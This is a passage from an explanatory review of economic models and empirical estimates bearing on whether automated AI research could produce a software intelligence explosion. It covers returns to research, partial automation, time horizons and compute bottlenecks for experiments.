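Unlike the 2024 figure, this one includes some gains from post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues warn that two families of models may not represent the rest.

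Ho's best guess has since risen to 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho counts all training compute, including post-training, and treats both better data and better algorithms as software progress. The figure is a judgement based on several studies, including *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined many tests into a single scale of ability. Its main method gave 6 times a year, and two alternatives gave 10 and 20.

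Part of the disagreement comes from differences between developers. Ho concedes that one of these statistical models assumes every laboratory has equally good software on any given date. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. It also finds that the improvements developers shared made training only 7.5 times more efficient, while compute for the leading models rose nearly 5,000-fold. If software efficiency tripled every year, a 7.5-fold gain would take less than two years.

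The table repeats Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI with each of the three headline rates.

| Software progress per year | λ/β | r with compute held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 3.5 times | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 0.67 |

Raising the assumed rate of software improvement from 3 to 10 times a year doubles the estimate. But if compute has an elasticity of two-thirds, software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for r to exceed 1 on fixed hardware. That rate is within Ho's interval but far from the central guess. Ho suspects that progress sped up with the recent growth of post-training, so 10 times a year may be too high for the earlier years in the OpenAI data.

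### What the historical record leaves out

Staff numbers are an imprecise measure of research effort, even for one company. Ho and Whitfill put the growth of OpenAI's staff at a factor of about 2.3 a year, whereas Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cite a factor of 1.6. Using the lower figure raises λ/β from 0.95 to 1.07. Industry-wide figures do not resolve the difference, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth of 110 per cent a year for software researchers and 140 per cent for laboratory headcount. If new recruits are less able than earlier ones, headcount also overstates the growth in research effort, which makes the estimate of r too low.

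Much of what these studies call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' designs do not seem different enough to explain such a gain. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with AI and pay specialist companies for more. They also train small models on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. This looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

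The effect of better data on r depends on whether AI researchers could produce that data themselves. Ho and Whitfill say they would consider an explosion less likely if most progress turned out to come from data, but add that AI systems might be able to filter data, write varied problems and build environments for further training. Gains that depend on human experts or on ever larger models would be harder to sustain if outside inputs were fixed.

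Growing compute may also have contributed to progress in ways that none of the estimates separate out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that software and compute improved together throughout the period, so some apparent software gains may have been possible only because training runs were getting larger. If so, r would be lower on fixed hardware than the historical figure. Largely for this reason, Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before, despite the higher estimate of software progress. Ho still puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a single year at about 15 per cent.

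Automated research would also differ from the research in the data. Economists developed Jones's law for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but an AI company might increase its research labour by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The law sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much progress can come from adding researchers, but this version is harder to estimate.

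Historical data also don't show how many ordinary researchers it takes to match one better researcher. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace an exceptional one. If so, gains in ability matter more than the usual models imply. In addition, the available estimates measure training efficiency, but the number of AI workers a company can run depends on how efficiently trained models run.

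### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and they propose several experiments. One would measure how much progress comes from training data. Past studies had to use published models, in which algorithms and training data changed together. An experimenter could train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data, and compare the results.

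Another experiment would give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measure how many useful innovations each group found. If groups with little compute did nearly as well as the others, a shortage of compute would be less of an obstacle to automated research. Random assignment matters because laboratories with the most compute also tend to attract strong researchers, so simply comparing laboratories cannot separate the effect of compute from that of the researchers' ability.

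Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could test ideas in small runs and save large runs for the best ones. Checking this at the scale of the most advanced models takes as much compute as training one, which few organisations can afford.

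## When only some research tasks are automated: Aghion, Jones and Jones, and Tadepalli

The threshold of r = 1 applies to research that AI systems do entirely by themselves. They currently do some research tasks and people do the rest, so a model of this period has to describe how the two kinds of work combine. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) supplied a framework for doing so, which later models of AI research have borrowed. It treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago.

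### Why the remaining tasks limit the whole

In this framework, production requires a range of tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. The tasks are complements (σ is below 1), so extra output of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. For example, an AI laboratory with unlimited code would still need someone to choose which experiments to run.

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described a similar pattern across whole economies. Farms and factories became much more productive, but their products also became cheaper, so farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy. Services that improved slowly took up a growing share and held back overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

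To apply the idea to AI research, let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour measured in equivalent researchers, and H the share of tasks that only people can do. If the laboratory divides AI labour evenly among the automated tasks and people evenly among the rest, research effort is

R = [(1 − H)^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + H^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to R = 1/[(1 − H)²/X + H²/L]. The table gives R relative to what the same people would achieve without AI.

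| AI labour, relative to human labour | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 times | 3.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 times | 4.0 | 55 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

With half the tasks automated, research effort cannot rise more than fourfold, however much AI labour there is. In general the limit is L/H^(1/(1−σ)), which rises as people concentrate on fewer tasks. But automating more tasks also spreads the AI labour more thinly, and total effort cannot exceed L + X. In the top row, automating more than 90 per cent of tasks therefore adds nothing, because the laboratory has only ten times its original labour in total.

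### Conditions for explosive growth

Aghion and colleagues find that if σ is below 1 and β is above zero, a one-time increase in the share of research tasks that are automated makes research permanently more productive but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. The number of machines rises as the economy grows, until the tasks still done by people determine the growth rate.

Suppose instead that automation continues, and that each year machines take over a fixed fraction θ of the tasks people still do. The people left are then spread over fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. If λ is one and the number of researchers grows at rate n, the long-run growth rate of technology is

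[n + θ/(1 − σ)]/β

If the number of researchers is constant, σ is 0.5 and β is one, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year sustains growth of 2 per cent a year. Growth never accelerates, even as the automated share approaches 100 per cent. In a similar simulation of goods production, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income when machines do almost all tasks, because the few tasks left to workers are essential and expensive.

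Explosive growth requires more, and if σ is below 1, it cannot happen while only people can do some fixed share of tasks, however small. If machines do all the research and the economy keeps building more of them, output reaches infinity in finite time if β is below 1. When λ is 1, this threshold is the same as r = 1. If machines do all the work of producing goods but not of finding ideas, growth accelerates without limit but output stays finite at every date.

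If σ is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. For example, if machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and β is 0.5, the economy explodes when a one per cent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a per cent. An annotated copy of the chapter marks one step in the proof of this result as wrong and credits Phil Trammell with a correct version. If σ is above 1, people are not essential, and accumulating machines alone can produce an explosion. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues consider a σ below 1 the natural case.

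They also point out that full automation may not be enough. AI might absorb existing knowledge faster than people, but that would not increase the number of easy discoveries left to make. Some essential processes also face physical limits, such as the maximum efficiency of a power station. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated.

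### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do at enormous speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of these links. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones holds this view even though he readily accepts that AI capabilities will continue to grow very rapidly.

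In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. In their account, most of the benefit comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster. The estimate depends on when each task was automated. They dated this by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

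Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which new ideas lead to more automation, including of research, and more automation leads to more ideas. If automation follows its historical pattern, annual economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. They describe these numbers as preliminary.

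*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, with growth of 13 per cent in 2040, is too slow, and expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because of earlier automation.

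A software intelligence explosion requires much less automation than these scenarios do. Machines would have to take over the tasks of AI research, but not tasks such as construction and nursing, which economy-wide growth also depends on. Slow economic growth would therefore be weak evidence against a software explosion. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a particular field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

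### Capability and efficiency in AI research

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI builds these three quantities into a model of AI research. Tadepalli, too, doubts the implication of Jones's law that enough mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

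Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Both depend on a general level of AI technology, A. This A is an abstract index without natural units, so it no longer stands for algorithmic efficiency itself. The model has three equations besides the formula for research effort:

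growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

H = A^(−μ)

X = c · Z · A^η

Z is the fixed amount of inference compute, and c is a constant. A one per cent rise in A shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ per cent and increases AI labour by η per cent. People always keep some tasks, but their share approaches zero as A grows.

We can derive the conditions for an explosion from the two limits on research effort in the previous table. Total effort cannot exceed L + X. Since L is fixed, this limit eventually grows in proportion to A^η. If research effort keeps up with it, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λη−β), which rises with A only if

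λη > β

The other limit is the ceiling set by human tasks, L/H^(1/(1−σ)). Substituting A^(−μ) for H turns this into L·A^(μ/(1−σ)). If research effort follows this ceiling, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β), which rises only if

λμ > (1 − σ)β

Tadepalli proves that research effort eventually grows in line with whichever limit rises more slowly. An explosion therefore occurs if and only if both conditions hold. In this model, the two conditions also imply a finite-time singularity.

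Suppose λ is one and both β and σ are 0.5. Each time A doubles, harder ideas slow its growth by a factor of 1.41, so progress accelerates only if research effort rises by more than 41 per cent. With each doubling, AI labour must therefore grow by more than 41 per cent, and the human-only share of tasks must fall by more than 16 per cent, because a 16 per cent fall raises the ceiling by 41 per cent.

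Tadepalli compares rising efficiency to population growth among AI researchers. If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the tasks left to people eventually hold research back, which is the Baumol effect again. In the opposite case, the laboratory spreads a nearly fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks.

The steady automation studied by Aghion and colleagues produced no explosion because its pace was constant. In Tadepalli's model, faster progress also makes automation faster, so growth can accelerate without research ever becoming fully automated. But the conditions concern what happens once A is large, so they don't determine when acceleration would begin, and progress could speed up for a while even if one of them didn't hold.

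### From time horizons to automated tasks

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how automated each one is, but it has published only overall shares. Tadepalli instead infers the rate of automation from METR's time horizons.

The calculation assumes that whether AI can do a task depends only on how long the task takes an expert. A system with a time horizon of four hours can do every task that takes an expert less than four hours and none that takes more. If we weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, the human-only share H is the fraction of all working hours spent on tasks longer than the time horizon.

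Tadepalli then assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern often used to describe incomes, in which the share above a given level falls by the same factor each time the level doubles. Above a minimum length T₀,

H = H₀ · (T/T₀)^(−k)

where T is the time horizon and H₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than T₀. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then multiplies H by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4, so it automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. If the time horizon grows at a steady rate, H shrinks k times as fast.

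The estimate of k comes from 96 tasks that METR paid skilled people to complete. Only 15 took longer than four hours, the threshold for the fit, and the longest took 18.5 hours. In this sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74 per cent of the total hours, and tasks longer than eight hours account for 37 per cent. The share halves as the task length doubles, instead of falling by 60 per cent. Fitting all tasks above one hour gives a k of 0.52, while data on programmers' work in open-source projects give 1.87.

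A long time horizon may also be a poor guide to research ability. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and METR acknowledges that they differ systematically from real work. If some short research tasks are hard for AI because they require judgement, automation could proceed more slowly than the time horizon suggests. The model also depends on the Pareto pattern continuing for tasks that take weeks or months, for which the sample contains no measurements.

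### Calibrating the two conditions

The parameters η, μ, β and λ cannot be measured separately, because A has no natural units. But on a steady historical path, as with r, we can write the two conditions in terms of growth rates that researchers can observe. Tadepalli defines efficiency returns as

r_E = λη/β = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

and capability returns as

r_C = λμ/[(1 − σ)β] = rate at which H shrinks / [(1 − σ) · growth of research effort]

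An explosion requires both to exceed one. The calibration uses six inputs, with growth rates continuously compounded.

| Input | Central value | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Annual growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Annual growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
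| k, from the distribution of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The time horizon's growth rate of 1.93 a year corresponds to a doubling every 131 days, METR's figure for the period since 2023. Only part of this growth came from software, so Tadepalli multiplies the rate by 0.46, the share implied by Whitfill and colleagues' estimates. H then shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year. Dividing this by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives capability returns of 3.45 using unrounded inputs, well above the threshold.

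The returns to research on efficiency are 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. Doubling cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the pace of progress.

### How quickly AI becomes cheaper to run

Because the supply of AI labour depends on inference rather than training, Tadepalli gives half the weight to Hans Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of inference efficiency. They tracked the price of using openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

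Three training-based estimates split the other half of the weight equally. The last column of the table shows the efficiency returns each estimate would give if used alone, with research staff growing at the central rate.

| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Pre-training of language models to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
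| Training of image classifiers to a fixed accuracy | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that work at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

The lowest figure comes from experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it depended on training runs getting larger. The gain available at every scale was only about 2.6-fold over the whole period. This supports the concern that past software gains relied on growing compute.

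The inference estimate has different weaknesses. It covers only a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, and it relies on prices, which can change for reasons other than efficiency. Without the correction for hardware, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. Some of that fall reflects developers spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run. With a fixed stock of chips, the extra training would leave fewer chips for other research.

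The growth of research effort matters just as much, since it is the denominator of both ratios. Tadepalli counts only staff. Ho and Whitfill's measure combines staff with computing for experiments and grows at 1.15 a year. Using it would reduce efficiency returns to 0.80, which is below the threshold, but capability returns would still be about 2.6.

### What the simulation says about an explosion

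To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from distributions based on their ranges.

| Result | Share of draws |
| --- | --- |
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49 per cent figure is the share of draws, from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, that produce an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, because the evidence is too noisy and too tied to past AI development to support a precise probability. The median of the smaller of the two returns is 0.99, so growth in a typical draw is almost exactly exponential.

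Efficiency returns are smaller than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws. This result is more robust than the 49 per cent figure because changing the growth rate of research staff changes both returns by the same proportion. It is still sensitive to σ, which nobody has estimated directly. The central value of 0.61 comes from *GATE*, which models the whole economy. If σ were zero, the central estimate of capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35, much closer to the efficiency returns.

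Uncertainty about efficiency growth matters most. Learning its true value would, on average, remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for learning all five other inputs together. An explosion occurs in almost none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The simulation may understate this uncertainty, because its range for efficiency growth excludes the lowest of the four estimates it is based on.

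Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion could focus on efficiency, because reducing efficiency returns by about 6 per cent from their central value would rule one out in the model. However, the 95 per cent interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator could not know whether a 6 per cent reduction was unnecessary or far too small.

### Computing that the model omits

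Tadepalli's model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, not compute for experiments or for training new systems, so it cannot show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. Tadepalli describes compute for experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

This omission could change the conclusion. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.5 for labour, for example, an explosion would require efficiency returns of 2 rather than 1. The central estimate of 1.07 is well below 2, although the upper end of its interval is not.

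Tadepalli's model treats AI that becomes better than people at a task, such as choosing research directions, only as more efficient at that task. Within each task, many poor attempts can therefore still replace one excellent attempt, an assumption Tadepalli wanted to avoid for research as a whole. The model is also unsuited to a world in which AI does all the research, because it assumes people always keep some tasks.

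### Apple-picking and the improvements within reach

In Tadepalli's model, AI that can do a task keeps contributing as long as more of that task remains. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that AI can find only certain improvements and eventually runs out of them. They compare AI to a cheap, quick robot that picks apples beside a person but can reach only the lower branches.

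Let q be the share of possible improvements within AI's reach. Let E_H and E_A be human and AI effort, each measured as spending multiplied by the rate at which it finds improvements. The share of improvements still to be found is

q · e^(−E_H − E_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−E_H)

People and AI both reduce the first term, but only people reduce the second. Suppose q is 0.6 and nobody has yet worked on the problem. With 3 units of effort, AI finds 57 per cent of all possible improvements. Another 3 units adds less than 3 percentage points, and AI alone can never find the remaining 40 per cent.

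A laboratory should therefore use AI until its returns fall to the level of human returns, then go back to people. After that, each unit of human effort removes the same proportion of the remaining improvements as it did before. Each new AI model produces a jump in progress, and then the earlier pace resumes. Frequent model releases could make these jumps look like a smooth rise. The basic model leaves out the possibility that human discoveries create new improvements that AI can make.

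Cunningham and Shetty find some support for this in a public competition to train a copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a new training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21 per cent. The AI contributions they describe each reduced it by about 1 per cent, by replacing slow code or combining operations. In a separate project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they made training about 11 per cent faster. These examples are from spring 2026 or earlier, and a stronger model would find improvements that these models could not.

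The pattern also affects how we should interpret time horizons. If one AI agent achieves as much as a person does in a week, two agents together may achieve little more than one, because they find the same improvements. A time horizon measured on a problem that only people have worked on will therefore overstate what AI can add once other agents have tried that problem.

AI can still improve itself in this model. Each generation's reach depends on how many improvements earlier generations and people have found. Progress sustains itself if enough improvements lie just beyond the current reach that a small extension yields the gains needed for the next one. In terms of time horizons, each doubling must improve AI research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation.

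The models therefore disagree about how much additional AI labour would speed up research. Cunningham and Shetty assume AI labour is abundant, so progress depends on extending AI's reach, which roughly corresponds to Tadepalli's capability. In Tadepalli's calibration, capability improves quickly enough, and AI labour is scarce. Running many more copies of one model on a research problem for much longer could help distinguish these views. If useful improvements kept arriving, a shortage of AI labour would be the more plausible constraint. If they soon stopped, making the same model cheaper to run would do little to speed up research.

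## Whether compute for experiments limits automated research: Whitfill and Wu

Cheaper AI labour speeds up research only if the extra AI researchers have something useful to do. Suppose a company with a fixed stock of chips could run a million AI researchers, each able to do every task its human staff do. They could devise and code far more experiments than the staff. But researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change to an AI system will help, and every test uses computing power, so most of them might spend their time waiting for results. Tadepalli left this problem out of the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

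Sceptics expect the shortage of compute for experiments to get worse. They argue that AI researchers could plan experiments better, but once the plans were as good as possible, adding more researchers would not help. If ideas kept getting harder to find, each new idea would take more experiments, and progress on fixed hardware would slow down.

### How scarce compute limits research effort

Economists express this objection through the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let K be experiment compute, L be research labour (human and AI together), and γ be the weight on compute. Research effort is

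R = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), the formula Davidson and Houlden used. The table shows how research effort changes when labour rises and compute stays the same, if the two have equal weights and effort starts at 1.

| σ | Labour rises 100-fold | Labour rises a million-fold | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
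| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

When σ is below 1, effort R cannot exceed K/γ^(σ/(1−σ)). Duplicated work limits the pace of progress further, because the rate of discovery depends on R^λ. If λ is 0.6 and effort can rise at most 32-fold, the pace can rise at most eightfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software intelligence explosion. They assume that the company's chips and human staff stay fixed and that AI can replace any human researcher, so research labour grows with algorithmic efficiency, A.

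| σ | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | λ/β > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) · λ/β > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling, and growth can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of people could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

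These conditions apply once AI labour is very abundant. Before then, progress can accelerate for a while even if σ is below 1. How long this lasts depends on labour's elasticity, which starts at 1 − γ and falls as labour outgrows compute. With equal weights and Davidson and Houlden's central values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, acceleration ends once labour has grown about fivefold if σ is 0.83, or by 40 per cent if σ is 0.5.

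### What four companies' choices suggest

σ measures how a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes, so researchers can estimate it from companies' past choices. Whitfill and Wu did this for OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They allowed for lasting differences in productivity between the companies.

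Their estimate depends on what counts as an experiment. In the raw-compute version, K is the amount of computing available for research. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, yet wages fell as a share of spending. The companies must therefore have increased their use of compute by more than enough to offset its lower price, which makes compute and labour substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

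The frontier-experiment version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. It replaces K with the number of such experiments a company can afford, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes eight times bigger, an experiment at a tenth of that size costs four times as much. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages in this way. Wages still fell as a share of spending, so companies did not substitute enough labour to offset the higher cost of experiments, which implies that experiments and labour are strong complements. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

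Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

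Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates how robust the raw-compute version is. Changing how they calculate compute prices moves its estimate below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements. Both that estimate and the one for 2020 onwards are within about one standard error of 1.

The data are also poor. The main estimates use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they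 acknowledge that it could make the frontier estimate badly wrong.

By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90 per cent went on scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Epoch AI based this estimate on press reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and its own estimates of what the final runs cost. If both accounts are right, much of the spending reported as "training" actually went on experiments. An error in the ratio would not bias the estimates of σ if it were the same factor every year, but it could if the factor changed over time.

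This estimate also affects calculations that assume σ is 1. Ho and Whitfill counted only $1 billion as research compute. Counting the whole $4.5 billion would raise compute to about 87 per cent of spending on compute and salaries, and lower labour's exponent from one-third to about 0.13. An explosion on fixed hardware would then require λ/β to exceed 7. However, companies use some of that compute to generate data, and compute's share of spending doesn't measure how easily labour could replace it.

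### Which version is right

The main question is whether researchers need larger experiments as models grow. If they can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models, the raw-compute version is closer to the truth.

Whitfill and Wu offer one statistical reason to prefer the frontier version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the calculation should not change the estimate of σ, but it does. This is weak evidence, because they estimate research compute by dividing their training compute figures by three. Any error in the training figures appears in both, so adding training compute could change the estimate even if the raw-compute version were correct.

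Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. Like Ho and Whitfill, they propose randomised experiments, but they would vary labour as well as compute, using AI instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Managers' answers could distinguish between the two main estimates. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 47 per cent if σ is 2.58, and not at all if σ is zero. But the increase is 38 per cent if σ is 0.7 and 41 per cent if σ is 1, which is too small a difference for any manager to detect by guessing. To show whether research has a ceiling, an experiment would have to change the ratio of labour to compute by much more than a factor of two. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised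 trials.

### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes the objection seriously but argues that evidence from other industries overstates it. Estimates of σ between labour and capital in the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. The estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7. Extra workers in a washing-machine factory have few ways to make up for missing machinery, whereas AI researchers could write more efficient code, choose more promising ideas, test them on smaller models and stop failing experiments early.

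The economic data also cover a narrow range of conditions. According to Forethought, the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply AI labour many thousands of times. Estimates covering longer periods tend to give higher values of σ, perhaps because businesses develop new methods suited to their inputs. AI researchers who think quickly might make such changes in days or weeks.

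Most studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey of only eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best employee instead of its median one. If that guess is right, σ must be above 0.7 when the inputs have equal weights, because at 0.7 even unlimited labour raises effort only fivefold.

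For these reasons, Forethought thinks that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages. In this range, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 10 to 32. That would be a very large speed-up, but it could still not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. At the bottom of the range, with Davidson and Houlden's exponents, acceleration stops after labour has grown about fivefold, and full automation as they define it already multiplies labour by 900. So if compute and labour matter equally at today's ratio, full automation would make progress much faster, but the pace would then begin to slow.

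A different reply avoids this problem because experiments grow along with labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an experimental model of a given ability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs to research would then double, so research effort would double whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion would again be λ/β > 1.

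Sceptics answer that experiments must keep up with the best models. More efficient software lets a company train a better model with its largest training run, but an experiment that uses 1 per cent of the company's compute still uses 1 per cent, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Forethought responds that this number has fallen considerably over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a σ of zero with a fixed number of experiments needed for each discovery. It is weaker evidence against milder complementarity, because the number of researchers was also rising and they may have become better at learning from small tests.

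A company could also stop making its models bigger and work on training equally capable ones with less compute. Each experiment would then use a smaller share of the company's compute. But the company would eventually have to find out whether the new methods also worked in larger or more capable models. In an article for Epoch AI, researchers from the University of Chicago's XLab report that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

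Savings from cutting waste are limited too. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, so better code can at most double its speed. Forethought points out that AI systems need only one route around the compute shortage, such as better tools for existing models or training data that AI generates. It estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software efficiency rises at least 100,000-fold within a year despite limited compute. Ho's estimate for a rise of that size is about 15 per cent, near the bottom of this range.

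### When better algorithms need bigger training runs

Even if AI researchers found better algorithms without large experiments, their company might lack the training compute to benefit from them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used retraining experiments to test how the gains from past innovations depend on the size of the training run. Tadepalli's lowest estimate of efficiency growth is based on these experiments.

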